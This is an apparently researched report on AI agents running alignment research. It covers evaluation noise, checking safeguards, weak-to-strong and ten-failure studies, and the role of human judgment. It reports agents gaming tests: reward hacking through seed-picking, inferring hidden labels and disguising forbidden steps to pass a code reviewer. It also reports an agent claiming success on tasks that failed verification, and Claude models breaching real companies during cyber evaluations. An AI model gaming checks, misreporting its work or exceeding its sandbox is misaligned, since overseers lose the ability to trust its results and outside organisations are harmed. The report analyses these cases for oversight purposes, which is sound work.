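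Differences between experimental results can arise by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at a set of programming tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run was used. In *SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, one setting did better with two of three random seeds, and another did better with the third.

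Retraining the best configuration from an agent's search can show that its score was partly luck. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) describes an agent's search for a better way to train a network on a physics problem. One of the winning configurations had a lower error in the search than in any of ten later retrainings. Its average error across the retrainings was still far below the baseline's, so the improvement was real but smaller than the search had measured.

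An agent can vary more than the settings. Two measures of sycophancy, two ways to score hedged replies, three ways to handle cut-off answers and nine settings already give 108 versions of the main result. Social scientists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. A researcher who tried all 108 versions by hand would know they had done so, but an agent can try them in an afternoon and report only one.

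Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested a way to keep the search visible. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one, for which a simple average is hard to beat. The agent could edit one script. A separate program, which the agent wasn't allowed to change, scored each version, and a log recorded every attempt. After three searches with 661 attempts in total, Shin assembled data from 2017 to 2025 and scored the best version from each search on it once.

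| Search | Error compared with the simple average, search data | Error compared with the simple average, later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three winners did well on the data that guided the search, but one did worse than the simple average on later data. The later data cover only 36 quarters, so even the two apparent successes could be luck. Shin also warns that a model may have memorized events from the test period, and calls the later data a guardrail rather than proof.

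Shin told the agent not to combine the original method with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. The log also showed that the second search, which did best, ended up with a largely different method. An instruction about what kind of method to look for is hard to enforce in software, unlike a ban on editing a file.

### Safeguards and their blind spots

The table applies seven safeguards to the cut-off answers. The times are rough guesses for the whole sycophancy experiment, not measurements.

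| Safeguard | Would it catch the cut-off answers? | Main blind spot | Researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Only if the test includes a cut-off answer | Cases that nobody thought of | 1 hour |
| Reading raw answers | Very probably | Rare errors | 1.5 hours |
| Plan fixed before the results | No | Bugs | 1 hour |
| Independent reimplementation | Only if it generates new answers without the same limit | Mistakes in the specification | 0.5 hours |
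| Held-out data | No | Bugs in the scorer | 1 hour |
| Second model as reviewer | Perhaps | Real numbers in the wrong place | 1 hour |
| Human code review | Perhaps | Lines that look harmless | 2.5 hours |

To test the scorer, the researcher might label 60 answers by hand, including hedged and incomplete ones, and check that the scorer agrees. The researcher could also test the whole harness by telling a model to endorse every false belief, which should give a score near 100%. Here that test would pass despite the bug, because a model that simply agrees gives short answers that don't reach the length limit. A better test counts the answers that end exactly at the limit and stops the experiment if there are more than a few.

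Enforcing verification in software seems to matter. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that relied on written instructions alone and claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the software rejected unverified results.

Someone who reads 20 random answers from the fine-tuned model has a 96% chance of seeing at least one that is cut off mid-argument. If the bug cut off only 1% of answers, the chance would be 18%, and they would have to read about 300 answers to raise it to 95%. Reading the answers whose scores changed after fine-tuning is more efficient. The model's behaviour hasn't changed in this example, so most of the answers that went from agreeing to not agreeing will be cut off.

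A fixed plan and held-out data protect mainly against selection. The plan sets the main measure, the settings and how to treat failed runs before anyone sees a score. The held-out data should be a second set of questions that the agent never sees and the researcher uses only once. Neither would fix the cut-off answers, because the harness would cut off answers to new questions too. The researcher should also keep the plan and the log outside the agent's control. Lee and colleagues told agents to supply records such as a dated plan and a log for each seed, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

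In a reimplementation, a second agent writes the harness from the specification without seeing the first agent's code. If it writes only a new scorer and runs it on the saved answers, it may repeat the error, because the file of saved answers doesn't contain the missing verdicts. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake.

Even simple bookkeeping checks need to be independent of the code they check. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

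### How well AI reviewers do

A second model can read far more than a person can, but its accuracy depends on what it is given. Luo and colleagues asked a model to decide whether AI-written projects contained faults such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when given the logs and code as well. According to the survey of autonomous research agents, automated reviewers also tend to overstate the merits of AI-written papers and penalise critical statements.

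Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested AI review of individual numbers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%). A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts at least 87% of the unsupported numbers, because most unsupported numbers are real values from another run.

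The researchers therefore wrote a stricter program that uses no AI model. It checks whether the words around a number in the paper match the labels around the same value in the files, and whether nearby false values would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. But it certified only about a third of the supported numbers, so a number without a certificate is usually fine but still needs a person to check it. The researchers also tested numbers they hadn't used to tune any of the methods. The program and Claude both accepted 52 of these, and 51 were correct.

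All these tools compare a report with the files behind it. *Beyond the Text* (2026) notes that a project can pass such a comparison and still have a flawed design. In the cut-off example, the report's 34% matches the file, but the figure is wrong in both.

### Code that its owner doesn't know

Human code review may miss the cut-off answers too. A line that limits answers to 200 tokens looks harmless, and whether it causes an error depends on how long the fine-tuned model's answers are. A researcher who approved that line among a thousand others probably wouldn't remember the limit on seeing longer answers, though they might if they had typed it themselves.

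Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer work directly on the code could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while agents produce more code to check. Liu makes a similar point about people without engineering training, who can now build experiments they couldn't have written themselves. Both are predictions, and Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose that companies measure it.

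Agents' logs can also show every command, failed run and change of plan, which people rarely write down. The logs help catch errors only if someone reads them or has a program search them. For example, Kon and colleagues had a model search each agent's logs for fake or placeholder data before they scored its experiment.

### What checking costs

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours researchers spend checking agent-written experiments. The guesses in the table add up to 8.5 hours. They assume the researcher reads 20 answers from each of the nine settings at 30 seconds an answer, and 1,000 lines of code at 400 lines an hour.

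About half of this work would be necessary even if the researcher had written the code. Using an agent adds about four hours, mainly for the code review, the reimplementation and going through the AI reviewer's warnings. In the earlier example, agents cut the experiment from 40 hours of work to 25. The extra four hours bring it to 29, so the uplift falls from 1.6 to about 1.4.

A scorer needs testing only once before it can be used in many experiments, but someone has to read the raw answers behind each new result. AI review takes little time compared with producing the work it reviews. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, each submission took about 14 hours to produce and less than half an hour to grade. A person still has to decide which of the reviewer's warnings are right.

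For a researcher with only two hours, reading the changed answers and testing the scorer are probably the best use of the time, because the other safeguards mostly depend on the score measuring what it should. A researcher who plans to publish the result or train a model on it has good reason to apply the other safeguards too.

### Configuration errors that do harm

A badly configured experiment can also damage systems outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a "configuration error" gave the models access to the open internet.

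Anthropic found Claude's breaches of real companies only when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three models were involved and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Researchers therefore can't count on the model under test to notice that its targets are real and stop. Before each evaluation, they can have a program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address, and start the evaluation only if the attempt fails.

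## What happened when agents ran whole safety research projects?

Agents have outperformed people at choosing methods when someone had already defined the problem and built a way to score the results. When agents had to answer an open question and decide what a good answer would look like, they did all the engineering but produced work that experts rejected. The evidence comes from four studies published between March and August 2026, three of them by researchers working with Anthropic.

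### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model label training examples and training a stronger model on those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so a good training method gets the strong model to use what it already knows instead of copying the mistakes.

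The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% on a test, and the strong student would score 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. A later Anthropic study paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would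 cost $16,800, so the two efforts may have cost about the same.

The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student model had four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without access to the correct labels. It had code for common operations and for the earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings, and a server to which it could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times.

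Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. They call a few others "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of them. One of these kept only the half of the training examples on which the teacher's labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and scored 0.75. Several directions worked even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail.

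Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents received no directions and soon converged on a few ideas. That team still scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which would be a little under 0.69. The directions took people very little work and may account for much of the remaining gain, but one team in each condition is weak evidence.

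In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Without a workflow, they tended to test an idea's main assumption with little compute before running full training. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

### How well the weak-to-strong methods transferred

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and so were in effect choosing methods on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and tried two of the methods on new tasks, which involved judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They allowed retuning of the settings but no changes to the methods.

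The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

A trial at production scale found no clear benefit. The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers tried only one simple way of obtaining them. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that scored 0.78, which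 was good but not the best. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore slightly overstates the failure when its full headline says that the results "vanished in production", since nobody has reported how the best method would perform there.

The agents also reward hacked. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which also bypassed the problem under study. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in their own scores.

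None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game. Fixes to the environment led to new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which is too few for this kind of search. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

### Ten alignment failures

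Two of the same researchers took part in a larger study in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. This time the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to train ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, out of small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

For each failure, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks whose scores the agents would try to improve. They also chose one benchmark that the agents never saw and three tests of general ability, covering knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method's score on each safety benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 60% to 70% would close a quarter of the gap.

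The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For example, closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 43%. If any benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero, which discouraged agents from working on the easiest benchmark alone.

Each project began with four agents that surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

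1. Read the survey, the other agents' findings and a leaderboard of methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and write a short paper about it, without results.
3. Submit the code and the paper for automated review.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

The system locked each paper before training, so an agent couldn't later change its reasons to suit the result. One monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper described the code accurately. The evaluator returned only scores and kept the hidden benchmark under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. Agents in this study submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which made it much harder to extract the answers one at a time.

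The table gives the result for each failure. The last column shows how long the agents took to outperform the best idea from a group of human researchers.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours to pass the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
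| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case they also reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, which generated new scenarios. Petri is the stronger test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to decide which leading method to take forward. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark, rather than several, found methods that didn't generalise.

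The study's appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The mathematics score also fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking project. These methods passed because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop generally had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to fail the check. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Detecting a two-point loss in mathematics in the sycophancy experiment would take a much larger test.

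### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write up a method. They could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented all 30 ideas and trained each with three seeds.

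The agents did better than humans on all seven failures for which there were human ideas. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%.

These figures overstate the difference in the quality of ideas, because the people never saw a score. An agent whose first attempt failed on one benchmark could read the result and fix the method, while a researcher whose idea had the same flaw got zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck has probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues give both reasons for not treating the figures as a direct comparison.

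Agents can try so many methods because they cost less than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

A second experiment gives a better idea of whether human guidance helped. Chen and colleagues started one new project from each of the 30 human ideas and compared these with 30 projects in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, though distinct directions had made a large difference in the April study.

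Human ideas may have made no difference because the agents already had access to similar ones. Both groups read the same literature survey, and agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. Agents generally stayed close to published work. In the sycophancy project, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can find and refine known techniques without help, but weak evidence that people have nothing to add where little has been published.

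Chen and colleagues also tested having an automated judge reject methods that weren't new enough. For both failures they tried, sycophancy and power seeking, the winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Another test removed parts of the system one at a time. The sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, and the two starting scores (23.3% and 29.4%) differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect.

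### How often the agents cheated

After the projects ended, an automated monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only the resubmissions gained anything. One reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

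The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the final reviewer was the same model as the researchers and may have missed the same things they did. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more determined to raise its score might try harder.

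### Training a stronger Claude model

Most of the August experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. In one exception, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

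The comparison behind this apparently remarkable saving favours Sonnet 5, which chose its data to do well on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent problems that the audit didn't cover. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A3, an agent with a fixed method

An earlier system left agents much less choice. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent guesses what kind of request causes the problem and generates more of them, along with harmless requests that look similar. Another fine-tunes the model repeatedly, using the same training method each time but adjusting the data mix and settings after each attempt.

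The harmless requests guard against the problem described earlier, where a model learns to contradict everyone. For sycophancy, they include conversations in which the user was right to correct the model.

On an outside sycophancy benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, with almost no change on two tests of general ability. The outside benchmark is a useful check because an agent had generated the pipeline's own training and test questions. Results were weaker on a Llama model, which lost other abilities easily. The agent devoted 85% of the training data to protecting those abilities, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two points. Reusing the first model's settings on the Llama model was much worse, cutting one general score from 46% to 12%, so choosing settings separately for each model still helped.

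### Two unpublished papers

The fourth study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, is the six-day experiment described earlier, which gave agents open questions and no score to improve. A team led from Princeton University took the central questions of two papers that nobody outside the projects had seen. Agents had to answer each question in a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, as the August study did, with $3,000 per question for model use and a separate allowance for chips.

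The first question was whether people can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights. This is directly relevant to safety because personality can affect how a model behaves in new situations. The second question was how to build a detector that warns when a model making predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

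The agents completed large literature reviews, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. No agent got stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected this to happen.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. The reviews gave these main reasons:

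- In the personality paper, the choice of five traits, such as cheerful and formal, seemed arbitrary, and the results didn't hold up when the agent tried ten.
- Its main measure counted words typical of each trait after training on text full of such words, which is close to circular.
- It found no advantage over an existing method given the same capacity.
- The detector paper tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".
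- The detector it proposed instead closely resembled two published ones and did much worse on real data than on artificial data.
- Both papers were hard to follow. The personality paper had only a single diagram and no charts of its results.

The agents' first ideas were much better than their final papers. Both reviewers thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and settled for less ambitious work. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The other agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline.

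The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but they buried serious criticisms among minor ones, and the agents treated all the criticisms alike. One outside AI reviewing tool rated early drafts more favorably, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

One result in the personality paper did interest its reviewer. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

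A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, produced similar failures. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for larger tests. It did find a real dataset with the kind of change the question was about, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes.

The test was small and imperfect. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had days to work on. The instructions required a paper, so an agent without a good result couldn't just report that it had failed. The software bug also forced 19 restarts across the two runs, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. It published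 the reviews and planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models.

### What people had already supplied

The four studies differ most in how much of the research design people had finished before the agents started.

| | Weak-to-strong | Ten failures | A3 | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How to learn from a weak teacher | How to fix a named failure | How to fix a failure shown in one example | A broad research question |
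| Measure | PGR | Three to five benchmarks, with a check on general ability | Failures, false alarms and general ability | A conference review form |
| Data | Training and test sets | Test sets | One example and some general training data | None |
| Environment | Code for earlier methods, scoring server | Training budget, evaluator, monitors | Fixed training pipeline | Virtual machine, chips, web access, AI reviewers |
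| Left to the agents | Training method | Training method and data | Examples, data mix and settings | Hypotheses, data, methods, measures and claims |

The tasks in the upper rows can take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from a safety benchmark before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, they would have read at least 2,000 questions and answers if they checked each benchmark separately. The agent's cost of $4 an hour doesn't include this work.

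The missing measure is a likely reason the agents failed on the unpublished papers. A weak model can't be the reason, because the same model succeeded on the ten failures. In the August study, an agent with a poor method got a low score half an hour after training began and tried something else. In the personality project, it got a list of criticisms and had to work out which ones mattered. Recognizing that the five traits were a bad choice was part of the research, whereas in the August study people had already settled the equivalent question by choosing the benchmarks.

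But the studies also set different standards. An agent in the August study only had to beat a score, and it could do so with a variation on a published method. The detector paper lost marks for being such a variation. Conference reviewers might also reject most of the August methods as unoriginal, even though some would be useful to a company that wanted a less deceptive model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis and others, argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people struggle to judge, because people may not notice the researchers' errors. Chen and colleagues cite this paper and accept that their results may not carry over to such tasks. Their own study also relied on Claude models to propose the methods, check the code, run the audits and judge them, so a blind spot shared by those models could affect every stage.

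The teams behind the weak-to-strong study, the ten failures and A3 have published their code, so outside groups can repeat the work with other models and judges. A more direct way to test the effect of the missing measure would be to give the same agents one of the unpublished questions twice, once as before and once with data and a measure chosen by the original authors.

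## Does human judgment become the bottleneck?

Human judgment probably becomes the main limit on much safety research once agents build the experiments, but the evidence is thin and there are good arguments for other limits. The answer also depends on the kind of judgment, since people use the word for at least four different decisions and agents handle some better than others.

| Decision | Example from the sycophancy experiment | When the researcher finds out whether it was right |
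|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Study sycophancy or deception | Months or years later, when other people use the result or ignore it |
| Designing the measure | Count endorsed false beliefs or abandoned correct answers | Often only when a model gets a better score without behaving better |
| Deciding which result to pursue | One data mix looks good on one seed: repeat it, debug it or drop it | Hours or days later, after the next run |
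| Saying what a result means | The model is less sycophantic, or it just writes longer answers | When someone tests the rival explanation, if anyone does |

The best evidence of AI progress is on choosing which result to pursue. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models the session up to that moment and had each propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

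The test favours the models because it covers only moments when the researcher chose poorly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, Mythos Preview would beat researchers more than half the time only if more than two thirds of the moments were detours. Such a model can still help a researcher who recognises a detour, but recognising one takes the same kind of judgment.

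### What people still decide at the labs

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company might keep deployment decisions with people no matter how good its models became, because someone has to answer for the consequences. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its list is closer to the table than OpenAI's.

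Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The finding that Claude "leads" 26% of the work comes from these ratings.

At level 4, a person still makes the request and supervises the work. None of the measured work has reached level 5, where, according to Mint, a system would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement. The index could therefore rise from 26% to 100% at level 4 while people still chose every question.

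The ratings have other weaknesses. Slack records may understate planning, just as counts of agents' text do. The Claude models that produce the ratings may also give Claude too much credit. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. Mint describes the index as a prototype.

### Is judgment scarce, or only undelegated?

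The simplest argument that judgment becomes scarce is that everything else gets faster. When an agent can turn any of a hundred questions into an experiment overnight, choosing among them matters more than it did when each experiment took a month to build. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

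But a decision that people keep for themselves doesn't necessarily slow research down. Judgment is a bottleneck only if better or faster judgment would noticeably increase the amount of useful research. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents do everything else, the researcher has enough time to direct 20 times as many projects. Time is then unlikely to be the bottleneck, but the quality of research questions might be, because the twentieth question may be much worse than the first.

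Agents may also get better at these decisions. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which have no clear specification, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model. However, a person had chosen each task. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher.

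### Designing evaluations that agents can't game

Wen and colleagues argue, based on their weak-to-strong study, that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. The scarce skill is then finding data, models and a measure that agents can improve on without overfitting (learning quirks of the test instead of solving the problem). Once such an evaluation exists, agents can supply the ideas. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken, which left more time for vaguer problems.

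The researchers' own tests show how much skill this takes. For the task of judging whether programs were correct, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't use difficulty to predict correctness. They also collected programs from many language models, so that it couldn't rely on any single model's style. An agent got around this by grouping the programs by the model that had probably written them, then working out which groups were more often correct.

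Researchers usually look for such shortcuts by testing a method on data that differs from the training data. That check failed here because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues recommend having agents work on several datasets at once and then testing their methods on completely new ones.

This answer is convincing for problems that people can turn into a score, but some of the judgment moves to choosing the score. To choose between the two measures of sycophancy, for example, a researcher has to decide what the question is. A score may also leave out practical requirements. Wen and colleagues mention that a company needs methods that use its hardware efficiently and fit its existing systems. And a score doesn't show why a method works. People can understand the agents' methods for now, but Wen and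 colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

### When can many trials replace good selection?

If testing an idea takes almost no resources, researchers may not need to predict which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste or just a diversity of ideas, if people judge taste only by results. For example, an elegant statistical model of the teacher's errors might do worse than training the student on its own answers. Many of the ideas Claude wrote in advance for the agents sounded principled but did not work. If predictions are this poor, testing every idea may be better than choosing among them.

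Whether it is depends on the score and the price of a trial. Suppose agents look for a method that reduces sycophancy. The methods they try have true gains that average zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The agents test each method once and keep the one with the best score. The table gives the winner's average true gain, in percentage points, for three kinds of score:

- The exact score always equals the true gain.
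- The noisy score adds a random error with a standard deviation of two points.
- The biased score is exact except for a loophole. One method in 100 makes the model write such long answers that the harness cuts them off, and shows a gain of 10 points when the true gain is zero.

| Methods tried | Exact score | Noisy score | Biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
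| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

Noise makes the search less effective and makes the winning method look better than it is. The top scorer among 100 methods appears to gain about 7.1 points on average, twice its true gain. More trials still help, and the researcher can rank the leading ten methods more accurately by testing them again on new questions.

With the biased score, a longer search eventually makes the result worse. The chance that at least one method uses the loophole is about 10% with ten methods, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The average true gain peaks at about 3.1 points with 20 to 25 methods and then falls. Retesting the winner with the same harness doesn't help, because the loophole adds the same 10 points every time. Someone has to read the answers and notice that they stop halfway.

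Suppose a researcher's judgment is good enough to pick methods whose true gains average two points instead of zero, with the same spread. With the exact score, the best of ten such methods gains 5.1 points, about as much as the best of 100 unselected ones. With the noisy score, it takes nearly 400 unselected methods to match the researcher's ten. With the biased score, the top-scoring method of the researcher's ten gains 4.6 points on average, even if one in 100 such methods also uses the loophole, and no number of unselected methods can match that.

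The price of a trial determines how much this judgment is worth. At $3 per chip-hour, two-hour runs on one chip cost $60 for ten methods and $600 for 100. Choosing ten saves $540, less than the price of four hours of work at $150 an hour, so it makes sense to test all 100. If each trial takes a day on 16 machines with eight chips each, ten methods cost about $92,000 and 100 cost about $920,000, so it is worth spending a lot of time choosing which ten to try.

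The example assumes that the 100 methods are independent, and 100 variations on one idea would explore much less. Wen and colleagues sorted the weak-to-strong agents' ideas into 11 families, and the agents without assigned directions kept to a few of them, such as training a model on its own output. Assigning directions took some judgment but little time.

Agents also need judgment within a search. One simple strategy keeps the methods with the best scores, makes small changes to them and discards the rest. Wen and colleagues point out that this can abandon a whole direction because one run had an unstable setting. An agent that reads the training log can find the fault, fix the setting and run the method again. By choosing better which results to pursue, the agent needs fewer trials.

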